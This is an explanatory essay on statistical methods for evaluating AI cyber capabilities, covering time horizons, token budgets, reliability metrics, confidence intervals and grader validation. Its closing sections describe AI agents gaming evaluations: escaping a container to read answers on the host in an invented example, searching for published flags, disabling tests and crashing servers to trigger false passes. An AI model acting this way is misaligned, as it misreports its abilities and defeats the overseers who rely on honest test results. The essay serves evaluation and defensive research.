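AISI calculates horizons from its suite of narrow cyber tasks, with a success threshold of 80 per cent and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI excludes its cyber ranges because it had only two.

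In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, a doubling time of eight months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from the results of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks.

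Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI could no longer say by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. To find where the curve falls, the evaluator needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If the model solves everything up to 12 hours, a curve that starts to fall at 20 hours fits the results as well as one that starts to fall at 200. The error bars therefore stretch far upwards, and a doubling time that included these models would depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

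The suite would have run out of hard tasks sooner without the limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI writes that with no limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate horizons. Keeping the limit makes models comparable over time, but the horizons then underestimate what the models can do, probably by more for newer models, which gain more from extra tokens. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI has few timings for the six longest tasks and a different group of experts might have been faster or slower. Undetected cheating would make a horizon too long, since the fitted curve treats every pass as a real success.

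### Success for a given budget, and its price

AISI and Irregular based their call for large budgets on reruns of part of their private suites with much higher limits, 50 million tokens for AISI and 1,000 turns for Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model might go from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

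A curve of success against tokens gives much more information than a single score, and it requires no additional attempts once the evaluator has made the long ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing such curves and comparing models over the same wide range of budgets. The study tested up to 12 models on seven suites, including 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, and found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets. The high-budget end of the curve indicates what a well-funded attacker could do, and the low-budget end indicates what someone with little money could do.

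Rules for submitting answers also affect the curve. In the two security suites, the program reported whether the model had succeeded and let it continue if it hadn't. One attempt can then contain many guesses, so the result is closer to pass@k than to the success rate of a first answer. An evaluator can also split the same budget, for example into five attempts of 10 million tokens instead of one of 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting helped most on questions with no working environment and least on software and mathematics tasks where the model builds on its earlier work. Security tasks resemble the latter, but the comparison did not include them.

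Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose a model costs one dollar per million tokens and makes ten attempts at a task. One attempt succeeds after 4 million tokens, three after 8 million and one after 30 million, while the other five fail.

| Token limit | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
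|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | $49 | $49 |
| 10 million | 4 | $88 | $22 |
| 50 million | 5 | $308 | $62 |

The evaluator pays for attempts that she stops too early if the limit is tight, and for attempts that will never recover if it is generous. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in their own data, and AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That suits an economic question, such as whether a criminal could attack at a profit, but is less suited to finding the limits of a model's ability, because in this example it would miss the fifth success.

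Single attempts cost a modest amount. AISI's attempts averaged about 10 dollars at the 50-million-token limit, and none reached 60 dollars. Irregular's ranged from under one dollar on easy challenges to nearly 100 dollars on a few hard ones. Most of the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats. Evaluators should report tokens as well as dollars so that readers can recalculate the cost if a provider changes its prices.

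Cost per success can also show progress that is not visible in other metrics. On CyScenarioBench, it fell by a factor of 2.7 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, according to Irregular's results in the system card. The success rate rose by a factor of 2.9, so most of the saving probably came from fewer failures rather than cheaper attempts.

### Twelve metrics of reliability

A defender who wants to let a model run unsupervised on her machines needs to know more than how often it succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four groups, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

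| Group | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on the task |
| Consistency | Kinds of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each kind of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of changes that would turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
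| Consistency | Resources | A score that falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools sometimes fail, divided by the normal rate, with a maximum of 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio when the instruction has the same meaning in other words |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success rate |
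| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of all pairs of a success and a failure in which the model was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success is 1 and failure is 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the model broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity (0.25, 0.5 or 1) in the tasks where it did break a rule |

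The four tasks with 10, 8, 2 and 0 successes have an outcome consistency of (1 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 1) / 4 = 0.68. The model with five successes on every task has an outcome consistency of 0, although both models have a success rate of 0.50. A task that a model always fails scores 1, so a model that fails every attempt is perfectly consistent. The metric is therefore informative only alongside the success rate.

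The Princeton researchers' comment to NIST drew on a preprint that covered 14 models. The published version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and corrects an error in how the preprint calculated outcome consistency. The team used 165 tasks from GAIA, a suite for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times under ordinary conditions and also tested the models with reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that failed with a probability of 20 per cent.

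Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Outcome consistency stayed low, and small models often matched or beat large ones on it. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled failing tools and changed formats well, yet many did worse when the instruction was reworded. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Recent models also broke fewer rules.

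These findings come from two suites unrelated to security, with one scaffold for each, so they may not apply to agents that defend networks. The metrics are also sensitive to faulty tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, and Rabanser's team found that calibration was clearly better on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves a task and is confident about it looks overconfident. Still, a security evaluator who already makes ten attempts per task can calculate outcome consistency without further runs and could test reworded instructions with little extra work.

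Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but leave safety out. A model that behaves safely 99 times and causes a catastrophe the hundredth time would still get a high average score.

### When one combined score misleads

Combining knowledge and agentic items raises a similar problem. A combined score misleads when a model can be good at one and poor at the other, and the decision depends on only one of them. Suppose a suite has 300 questions and 40 agentic tasks. Model A answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly and completes 10 per cent of the tasks, while model B answers 70 per cent and completes 40 per cent. If every item counts equally, A leads by 81 per cent to 66, because most items are questions. If each half counts equally, B leads by 55 per cent to 50. A government that worries about models carrying out attacks without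 human help should look at the agentic score alone, where B scores four times as high as A.

Tests of GPT-5.5 in biology show that knowledge and agentic results can differ. According to OpenAI's system card, the non-profit SecureBio found that the model outscored all the human experts on knowledge tests and ranked at or near the top among models. On one agentic suite it did well but no better than models already on the market, and on another it refused so often that the result was hard to interpret. An average would have hidden both the refusals and the difference between knowledge and agentic results. AISI also reports that models have far surpassed its expert baselines on biology questions, but calls knowledge alone "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

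Even a score based only on agentic tests can hide a weakness. Irregular measured GPT-5.5's average success rate at 98 per cent on simulated network attacks, 92 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, 54 per cent on evading detection, and 26 per cent on the long scenarios of CyScenarioBench. The unweighted average is 68 per cent, but the model completed only about a quarter of its attempts at the long scenarios, which are the closest of the four to a whole attack.

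Combining tasks into one score is reasonable when the same models do well on all of them. The common scale on which AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 relies on a similar assumption, because it gives each model one ability level across several areas of security. An evaluator can check the assumption by ranking the models on each part separately. If the rankings differ, as they do for models A and B, the evaluator should publish the separate scores so readers can choose the one that fits their decision.

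## Measuring the uncertainty of a score

The four tasks with 10, 8, 2 and 0 successes in ten attempts have an average success rate of 50 per cent. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between it and the average score over many repetitions of the test. Here it is about 5 percentage points if the score describes only those four tasks, and about 24 points if it describes similar tasks in general. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

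The 5 points apply to benchmark accuracy and the 24 points to generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, sets out this distinction. A developer who compares this week's version of a model with last week's on the same 40 tasks needs only benchmark accuracy. So does a company that has copied its own network into a cyber range to test whether a model can break into it. A government that asks whether a model can exploit browser flaws needs generalized accuracy, since attackers don't restrict themselves to the flaws in a test suite. Most claims about risk thresholds also require generalized accuracy. One genuine success is enough to show that a model can carry out a certain attack at all.

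### Variation between attempts and between items

If an evaluator reruns the same four tasks, the model might succeed seven times instead of eight on the second task. This variation between attempts is the only kind that affects benchmark accuracy. If she replaces the tasks with four new ones, the score may also change because the new tasks are easier or harder. An uncertainty estimate for generalized accuracy has to include both the variation between attempts and the variation between tasks.

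With *m* tasks, *n* attempts at each and a success rate of *pᵢ* on task *i*, the two standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √( Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / (*n* − 1) ) / *m*

generalized accuracy: *s* / √*m*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates. The first formula gives √(0.16/9 + 0.16/9) / 4 = 0.047. The tasks with ten and zero successes add nothing to it, because the model's results on them never varied. In the second formula, the success rates 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.476, and dividing by √4 gives 0.24.

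An evaluator might instead treat the 40 attempts as 40 independent results, which gives a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.08. This is too large for the score on these four tasks, because it treats the differences between them as random variation even though a rerun would use the same tasks. It is too small for the score on the wider population of tasks, because ten attempts at one task tell us little about other tasks. The formula would be roughly right for 40 different tasks with one attempt at each.

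More attempts at the same four tasks would barely reduce the uncertainty of generalized accuracy. The variance of the four success rates (the square of their standard deviation) is 0.227, and chance in the attempts accounts for only about 0.009 of it. Unlimited attempts would remove that part and leave a standard error of √(0.218/4) = 0.23. Spreading the same 40 attempts over 20 tasks, with two at each, would lower the standard error to about 0.11 if the new tasks vary as much as the old ones. At least two attempts per task are needed to separate variation between tasks from variation between attempts at the same task.

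This example uses four tasks only to illustrate the arithmetic. With so few tasks, the estimate of how much tasks vary is very uncertain, and the standard correction is to multiply the standard error by 3.18 instead of 1.96. The interval for generalized accuracy then runs from −26 to 126 per cent, so we cannot infer anything about the population from these four tasks.

### Small samples

The usual 95 per cent interval for a success rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. With few results, the interval can be very inaccurate. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0 per cent, although ten failures don't prove that the model can never succeed.

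The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true success rate at which the observed result would not be surprising, and it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96, its ends are

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For three successes in ten attempts, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the success rate is about 11 to 60 per cent. For 30 in 100, it narrows to 22 to 40 per cent. For no successes in ten, it is 0 to 28 per cent, so a model that failed every attempt may still have a true success rate of one in four. The Clopper-Pearson method guarantees at least 95 per cent coverage but usually gives wider intervals. For Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten attempts, it gives under 1 to about 45 per cent, compared with 2 to 40 per cent for Wilson.

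In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such methods on simulated results, for which the true success rate is known. They generated 80,000 sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal method's 95 per cent intervals contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The bootstrap, which randomly resamples the observed results many times and measures how much the average varies, also fell short of 95 per cent.

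Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian method did well in the simulation. A Bayesian method starts from a prior, which states how plausible each success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate as equally plausible, *c* successes in *n* attempts lead to a Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *n* − *c*) distribution. For three successes in ten attempts, the middle 95 per cent of this distribution runs from 11 to 61 per cent, almost the same as Wilson's interval. The simulation favoured this method somewhat, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When the true rates came from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation.

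Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal intervals are fine for large suites, but they argue that it is hard to tell in advance how large is large enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large suites. Large suites also often consist of small parts that need separate scores.

The bootstrap works poorly when a model succeeds every time, because resampling cannot produce a failure that never occurred. AISI uses a two-level bootstrap for its time horizons, drawing 1,000 new samples of both tasks and attempts to account for variation in each. But Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, so resampling those attempts cannot show how often it would fail at tasks of that length.

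### Items that share a source

All these calculations assume that items are independent. If ten capture-the-flag tasks come from one author, who always hides the flag behind the same kind of flaw, a model that solves one will probably solve the others. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (*v* − 1)*ρ*

where *v* is the number of items per source and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that lies between sources. For 40 tasks, five from each of eight authors, with *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 40 tasks are then worth about 18 independent ones, and the standard error is 48 per cent larger than the simple formula suggests.

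*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how reusing templates affects the spread of scores on school mathematics problems. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95 per cent interval was equally wide in both cases, and in the second it contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

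Templates are an extreme case. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 software repairs come from 12 projects, *ρ* was typically only about 0.04. Even so, the standard deviation was 7.1 points with 40 random tasks and 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two projects, so the 40 tasks from two projects gave about the same precision as 26 random ones. Security suites probably fall between templates and SWE-bench Verified, depending on how alike their tasks are.

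Evaluators can estimate the effect by resampling whole sources instead of single items, but only if there are enough sources. In Qiu's tests, the resulting 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 85 per cent of the time with ten templates, 53 per cent with two software projects and never with one. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in V8, so it has the same problem for any claim about browsers in general.

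To correct the intervals, Qiu takes *ρ* from earlier results. The public results of ten other systems on SWE-bench predicted the increase in spread for a typical new system to within 3 per cent, provided the test drew on at least two projects. Widening the intervals accordingly restored their coverage of the average success rate to 93–98 per cent. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts (pass@16), coverage on the ten-template design was still only 76 per cent. Evaluators who report pass@k on clustered security tasks therefore can't rely on this correction.

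A grouping of tasks adds uncertainty to a score only if another edition of the suite could have a different mix of groups. If every edition has ten tasks on web flaws and ten on cryptography, the difference in difficulty between the two subjects affects all editions equally and adds no uncertainty.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models attempt the same items, a hard item tends to lower both scores, and much of the luck in choosing items cancels out of the difference between them. In this invented example, each model answers the same 100 questions once.

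| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Model A wrong | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

An evaluator who has only the totals has to combine the two models' standard errors as if the models had answered different questions. The standard error of the difference is then 6.4 points and the interval runs from about −3 to 23, so A's lead of 10 points could be due to chance. If she has the results for each question, she can score a question as 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average is then 4.4 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 19, so A is probably better. An exact test supports this conclusion. If the models were equally good, the 20 questions that only one of them got right would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5 about 4 per cent of the time.

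Comparing the models' separate intervals would miss this, because the Wilson intervals overlap, at 66 to 82 per cent for A and 55 to 74 per cent for B. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian intervals as an alternative to pass@k, advises evaluators to declare a difference only when intervals do not overlap. This rule is cautious, but it loses the advantage of pairing.

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. With 100 questions and a true gap of 10 points, the paired test above has a power of about 63 per cent, so it would miss the gap in more than a third of repetitions. Evaluators often aim for 80 per cent, which requires approximately

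number of items = 7.8 × (standard deviation of the differences / gap)²

The differences in the example have a standard deviation of 0.436. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 150 questions, and detecting one of 3 points about 1,650. An evaluator should do this calculation before the test, using a standard deviation from a pilot or from earlier models. A result of "no significant difference" does not establish that two models are equally capable, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

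### GPT-5.5 against Claude Mythos Preview

At the expert level, the hardest in AISI's suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. That margin depends on the number of tasks and attempts, which can be inferred from the published percentages. Both scores, like the 52.4 for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 for Claude Opus 4.7, correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 105. GPT-5.5's earlier pass@5 of 90.5 per cent corresponds to 19 tasks out of 21. The expert level therefore probably has 21 tasks with five attempts at each, which would make GPT-5.5's lead 75 successes to 72.

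For generalized accuracy, the standard error depends on how much the gap between the models varies from task to task, which can't be calculated from the averages. If we assume a plausible standard deviation of 30 points for that gap, the standard error is 6.5 points and the interval runs from about −10 to 16. With a prior that favors neither model, the probability that GPT-5.5 is better at such tasks is about two in three, which is too low to support a ranking.

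Benchmark accuracy doesn't establish which model is better either. In the earlier run, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7 per cent of attempts and solved 19 tasks at least once. Both figures can be true only if at least seven tasks had both successes and failures. The standard error of its score on these exact tasks was therefore at least 2.5 points, nearly as large as its later lead over Mythos Preview, before allowing for chance in Mythos Preview's attempts. GPT-5.5's score also rose by 4.7 points between its two published scores, more than the gap between the models.

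Under the same assumption, 21 tasks give 80 per cent power only for gaps of about 18 points or more. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is just large enough. Detecting a true gap of 2.9 points would take more than 800 expert tasks, and nobody is likely to build that many. Separating close competitors on a cyber range also takes many attempts. If two models' true rates of completing The Last Ones were 20 and 30 per cent, AISI would need about 290 attempts with each model to detect the difference reliably, and it normally makes ten.

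When attempts are expensive, an evaluator can concentrate them on the items whose results are still uncertain. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that does this and stops when estimates are precise or stable enough. The evaluator should fix the stopping rule in advance. If she checks after every attempt and stops as soon as one model is clearly ahead, she will find false differences far more often than the stated error rate of 5 per cent. A stopping rule also can't make up for having too few tasks.

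### Mixed models and item difficulty

The calculations so far use each item's average and make few assumptions about how items differ. A generalized linear mixed model describes those differences with an equation. A simple version for model *j* and item *i* is

logit(*pᵢⱼ*) = *aⱼ* + *bᵢ*, with *bᵢ* drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), *aⱼ* is the model's ability, and *bᵢ* is how easy the item is. A model with an ability of 0 has a 50 per cent chance of success on an average item, 73 per cent on one with *b* = 1 and 27 per cent on one with *b* = −1. The common scale on which AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 uses the same idea.

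The software estimates all abilities and difficulties together, so the results of 20 other models help estimate each item's difficulty. However, the evaluator has to assume that the difficulties follow a bell curve and that each item's difficulty is the same for every model. The second assumption would fail if one model were strong in cryptography and weak on web flaws, but the evaluator could account for this by adding a term for each area.

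Keller and colleagues tried this approach on simulated data and on results from 22 models on three public suites: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). They compared it with two methods that use only averages. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the study, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond. Dividing the standard deviation of all results by the square root of the number of questions gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Repeated attempts at each question narrowed the intervals. The mixed model produced similar scores and further narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

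The mixed model also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models tested averaged about 83 per cent on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard. On the part about a small table of penguins, results were fairly consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On the part about whether logical arguments are valid, results varied less between questions but were less consistent on each. Further attempts at the same questions would therefore reduce the uncertainty more for the score on logical arguments, and new questions would reduce it more for the score on penguins.

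Estimated difficulties can also expose faulty items and wrong labels. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. Security suites also label tasks by their difficulty for people, and AISI could use the same method to check its four difficulty levels. None of the three suites tests security or requires long agentic runs, so the gain in precision may be different for tests that do.

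### HiBayES

AISI's own framework, HiBayES, combines mixed models with Bayesian statistics. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, tested it on the 165 GAIA tasks for general assistants. They had 11,650 results from four models, two of which they ran at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. For each combination of model, task and effort, with *n* attempts, the main equations are

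successes ~ Binomial(*n*, *θ*)

*θ* ~ Beta(*pφ*, (1 − *p*)*φ*)

logit(*p*) = model + difficulty level + *γ* × reasoning effort + task

The last line predicts an average success rate *p*, and the middle line lets the actual rate *θ* differ from it. If *p* is 0.5 and *φ* is 100, nearly all actual rates lie between 40 and 60 per cent. If *φ* is 1, about 41 per cent of them lie below 10 or above 90 per cent. The middle line is there because models passed or failed every attempt at most GAIA tasks, which the team describes as common in agentic tests. Seah and colleagues found a mix of passes and failures on about half of the InterCode tasks, so security tests don't always follow this pattern.

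HiBayES treats the effects of models, difficulty levels, tasks and reasoning effort (*γ*) as draws from common distributions. This is called partial pooling. It moves each estimate towards the average of its group, and moves it further when the estimate is based on less data. For example, if a model attempts a task only twice and passes both times, but other models usually fail that task, its estimated success rate will be well below 100 per cent.

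The software approximates the answer by drawing thousands of samples in four separate chains. The evaluator checks that the chains agree, that they contain enough effectively independent samples, and that few or no steps broke down numerically. These checks show that the software has solved the equations, but not that the equations suit the data. To check the equations themselves, the team recommends simulating results from the priors to see whether they are plausible, and comparing alternative equations by how well each should predict new data. On GAIA, the equations above did better than both a version without the middle line and one that also left out reasoning effort. The best of three candidates can still fit poorly, so an evaluator should also simulate results from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones.

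The priors need particular care when data are scarce, which is when HiBayES is supposed to help most. In another example, Luettgau and colleagues estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate at 47 per cent in coding and 84 per cent in reasoning. For success rates near 50 per cent, their prior made it unlikely that domains would typically differ from their average by more than about 5 points. With 1,257 coding results and 6,768 reasoning results, the data easily outweighed the prior. With only ten results in each domain, the same prior would have made the two estimates almost equal, hiding a real gap of 37 points.

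*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. This stability is an advantage only if the estimates are also accurate, because a strong prior can make even an inaccurate estimate stable.

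HiBayES also uses a questionable rule that treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 22 to 40 per cent for a model with 30 successes in 100 attempts, and 17 to 69 per cent for a model with four in ten. Under this rule they would count as equivalent, although the second model's true rate could be twice the first's. The second interval is wide only because the evaluator made few attempts. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 5 percentage points, and to claim equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

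### The case for simpler methods

Anyone with a table of results can recompute a Wilson interval or a paired difference in a spreadsheet. Reproducing a HiBayES estimate also requires the priors, the equations and the software version, and another evaluator may reasonably disagree with the priors. Simple methods also show when there is too little data, because the interval becomes very wide, whereas a mixed model may rely on its assumptions instead.

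*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) makes a related case for researchers with fewer than 100 items. It notes that only 16 per cent of more than 400 papers presenting benchmarks reported any statistics, and that mixed models are hard to fit to small samples. Arawjo's free program evalstats therefore chooses an interval and a test automatically, using simulations of which methods work for each data type and sample size. It favours paired comparisons, widens intervals when someone compares many models, and avoids the bootstrap for small samples.

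Arawjo also found in simulations that the paired Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend became unreliable above about 125 items. This is probably because the method draws 10,000 random guesses at the models' success rates and weights each by how well it fits the results, and fewer guesses fit as the number of items grows.

Averages per task and a paired difference are enough to compare two models with ten attempts each at the same 40 tasks. A mixed model is more useful when many models have attempted overlapping sets of tasks different numbers of times, as happens when a government adds tasks over several years, or when the evaluator wants to know how hard each task is. Running both methods takes little compute compared with the attempts. If their results differ substantially, the evaluator should find out which assumption causes the difference before publishing either one.

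Some samples are too small for any method. Evalstats gives no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo chose that limit partly because false positives were hardest to control in smaller samples without missing real differences. AISI had two cyber ranges when it reported its time horizons. An interval from ten attempts at one of them, The Last Ones, can describe a model's success rate on that network, but two networks are far too few to estimate how much the rate would vary across others.

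## Validating graders and detecting cheating

A confidence interval is calculated as if every recorded pass and failure were correct, but graders make mistakes. In a false pass, the grader accepts an attempt that did not do what the task requires. In a false failure, the model fails for a reason unrelated to its ability, such as the grader rejecting a correct solution.

A flag check compares two strings and almost never makes an error, but it doesn't show how the model obtained the flag. CAISI found that agents had discovered one Cybench flag in a configuration file, left there by mistake. A server-state check has a similar weakness. On CVE-Bench, a suite of real flaws in web applications, the grader checks the target server for a particular effect. One task requires the model to make the server hang by exploiting a specific flaw. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped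 responding, and the grader recorded a pass. Model graders can also misclassify an agent's behaviour. In the joint exercise by Seah and colleagues, a judge model identified that an agent had started a task but still classified the result as an outright refusal.

State checks also cause false failures. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a suite of computer tasks. This lowered the best open-source agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points.

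A grader can give the same result in every run and still be wrong. In τ-bench, 38 per cent of the airline tasks are impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, and the grader passes any attempt that leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that returns only empty replies passes all of these tasks. It scores 38 per cent in every run, with a standard error of zero for benchmark accuracy, and beats an agent based on GPT-4o.

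The damage depends on how often models really succeed. If *s* is the true success rate, *f* the share of unsuccessful attempts that the grader passes, and *m* the share of successful attempts that it fails, then

observed pass rate = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

*s* = (observed pass rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

Suppose *f* is 5 per cent and *m* is 10 per cent. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent then has an observed rate of 13.5 per cent, and a third of its passes are false. A model with a true rate of 80 per cent has an observed rate of 73 per cent, and only about one in 70 of its passes is false. False passes therefore distort results most on the hard tasks that evaluators use to look for new capabilities. With *m* at zero, the second formula is the correction for guessing. The formula works only if *f* and *m* are the same for every model, and they won't be if some models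 cheat more than others.

### BrokenBench

A model that can break into a target may also be able to break into the environment that tests it. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* with an invented test suite called BrokenBench. The suite gives an agent C programs in containers, each with a known flaw, and the agent has to name the type of flaw, find the function that contains it and write a working demonstration. The answers are stored on the host, the computer that runs the containers. In the example, the agent ignores the programs, discovers that its container can reach the host's management interface, reads the answers through it and submits them all. The team concludes that a test environment has to be more secure than the target.

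This argument has three premises: that the skills used to attack the target also work against the environment, that a model will use whichever method is easier, and that the grader won't detect it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues support the premise about skill by describing cheating and competence as expressions of the same capability. But finding a subtle memory error in a C program takes different knowledge from escaping a container, and a model could be good at only one of them. Much of the cheating that evaluators have found, such as searching the web for a published solution, took little security skill. Weak models can cheat in these ways too, so evaluators still have reason for concern when testing them.

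Whether a model cheats depends on its training and instructions as well as on whether it can. In the AISI study described below, models were caught trying to cheat in only 8 to 14 per cent of runs. Abdelnabi's team calls such restraint an inner protection, as opposed to outer protections such as hardware isolation. The team argues that evaluators shouldn't rely on restraint when a test measures the ability to attack. That is good advice for hard tasks. If a model solves 2 per cent of them honestly and passes another 8 per cent by cheating, four-fifths of its passes are false.

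The grader could in principle notice the theft in BrokenBench, because a reviewer who read the transcript would see that the agent had never examined the program. Running the demonstration on a fresh copy of the program wouldn't reveal the theft, because the stolen answers include a working exploit. Transcript review can replace some preventive measures, provided the reviewers catch the cheating.

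The team's conclusion is too strong. If the target is a well-vetted cryptographic library, nobody can build a whole test environment that is harder to break. A weaker, more plausible version is that the cheapest way to get a false pass undetected should cost more than an honest solution. An evaluator can check this by telling an agent to cheat. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest setting a budget, such as $10,000. If the agent can't compromise the environment for that amount, and honest solutions cost less, passes are more likely to reflect capability. The result holds only for the agent that tried, so the evaluator has to repeat the test when stronger models appear.

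Securing a test against cheating doesn't prevent every false pass. In another BrokenBench example, the agent writes a program to test the target, and a bug in that program causes a crash. The agent reports a flaw in the target. The grader only checks for a crash, so it records a pass, even though the agent broke no rules.

### Successful cheating in CAISI's transcripts

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman published a search of CAISI's old transcripts for cheating. They distinguish exposed solutions, where the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, from gamed graders, where it satisfies the automatic check without doing the intended task. A tool based on language models flagged suspicious transcripts, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating. The shares in the table are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases.

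| Suite | What the models did | Kind | Share of transcripts with a pass through cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and published solutions | Exposed solution | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | Exposed solution | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | Gamed grader | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | Gamed grader | 4.8% |

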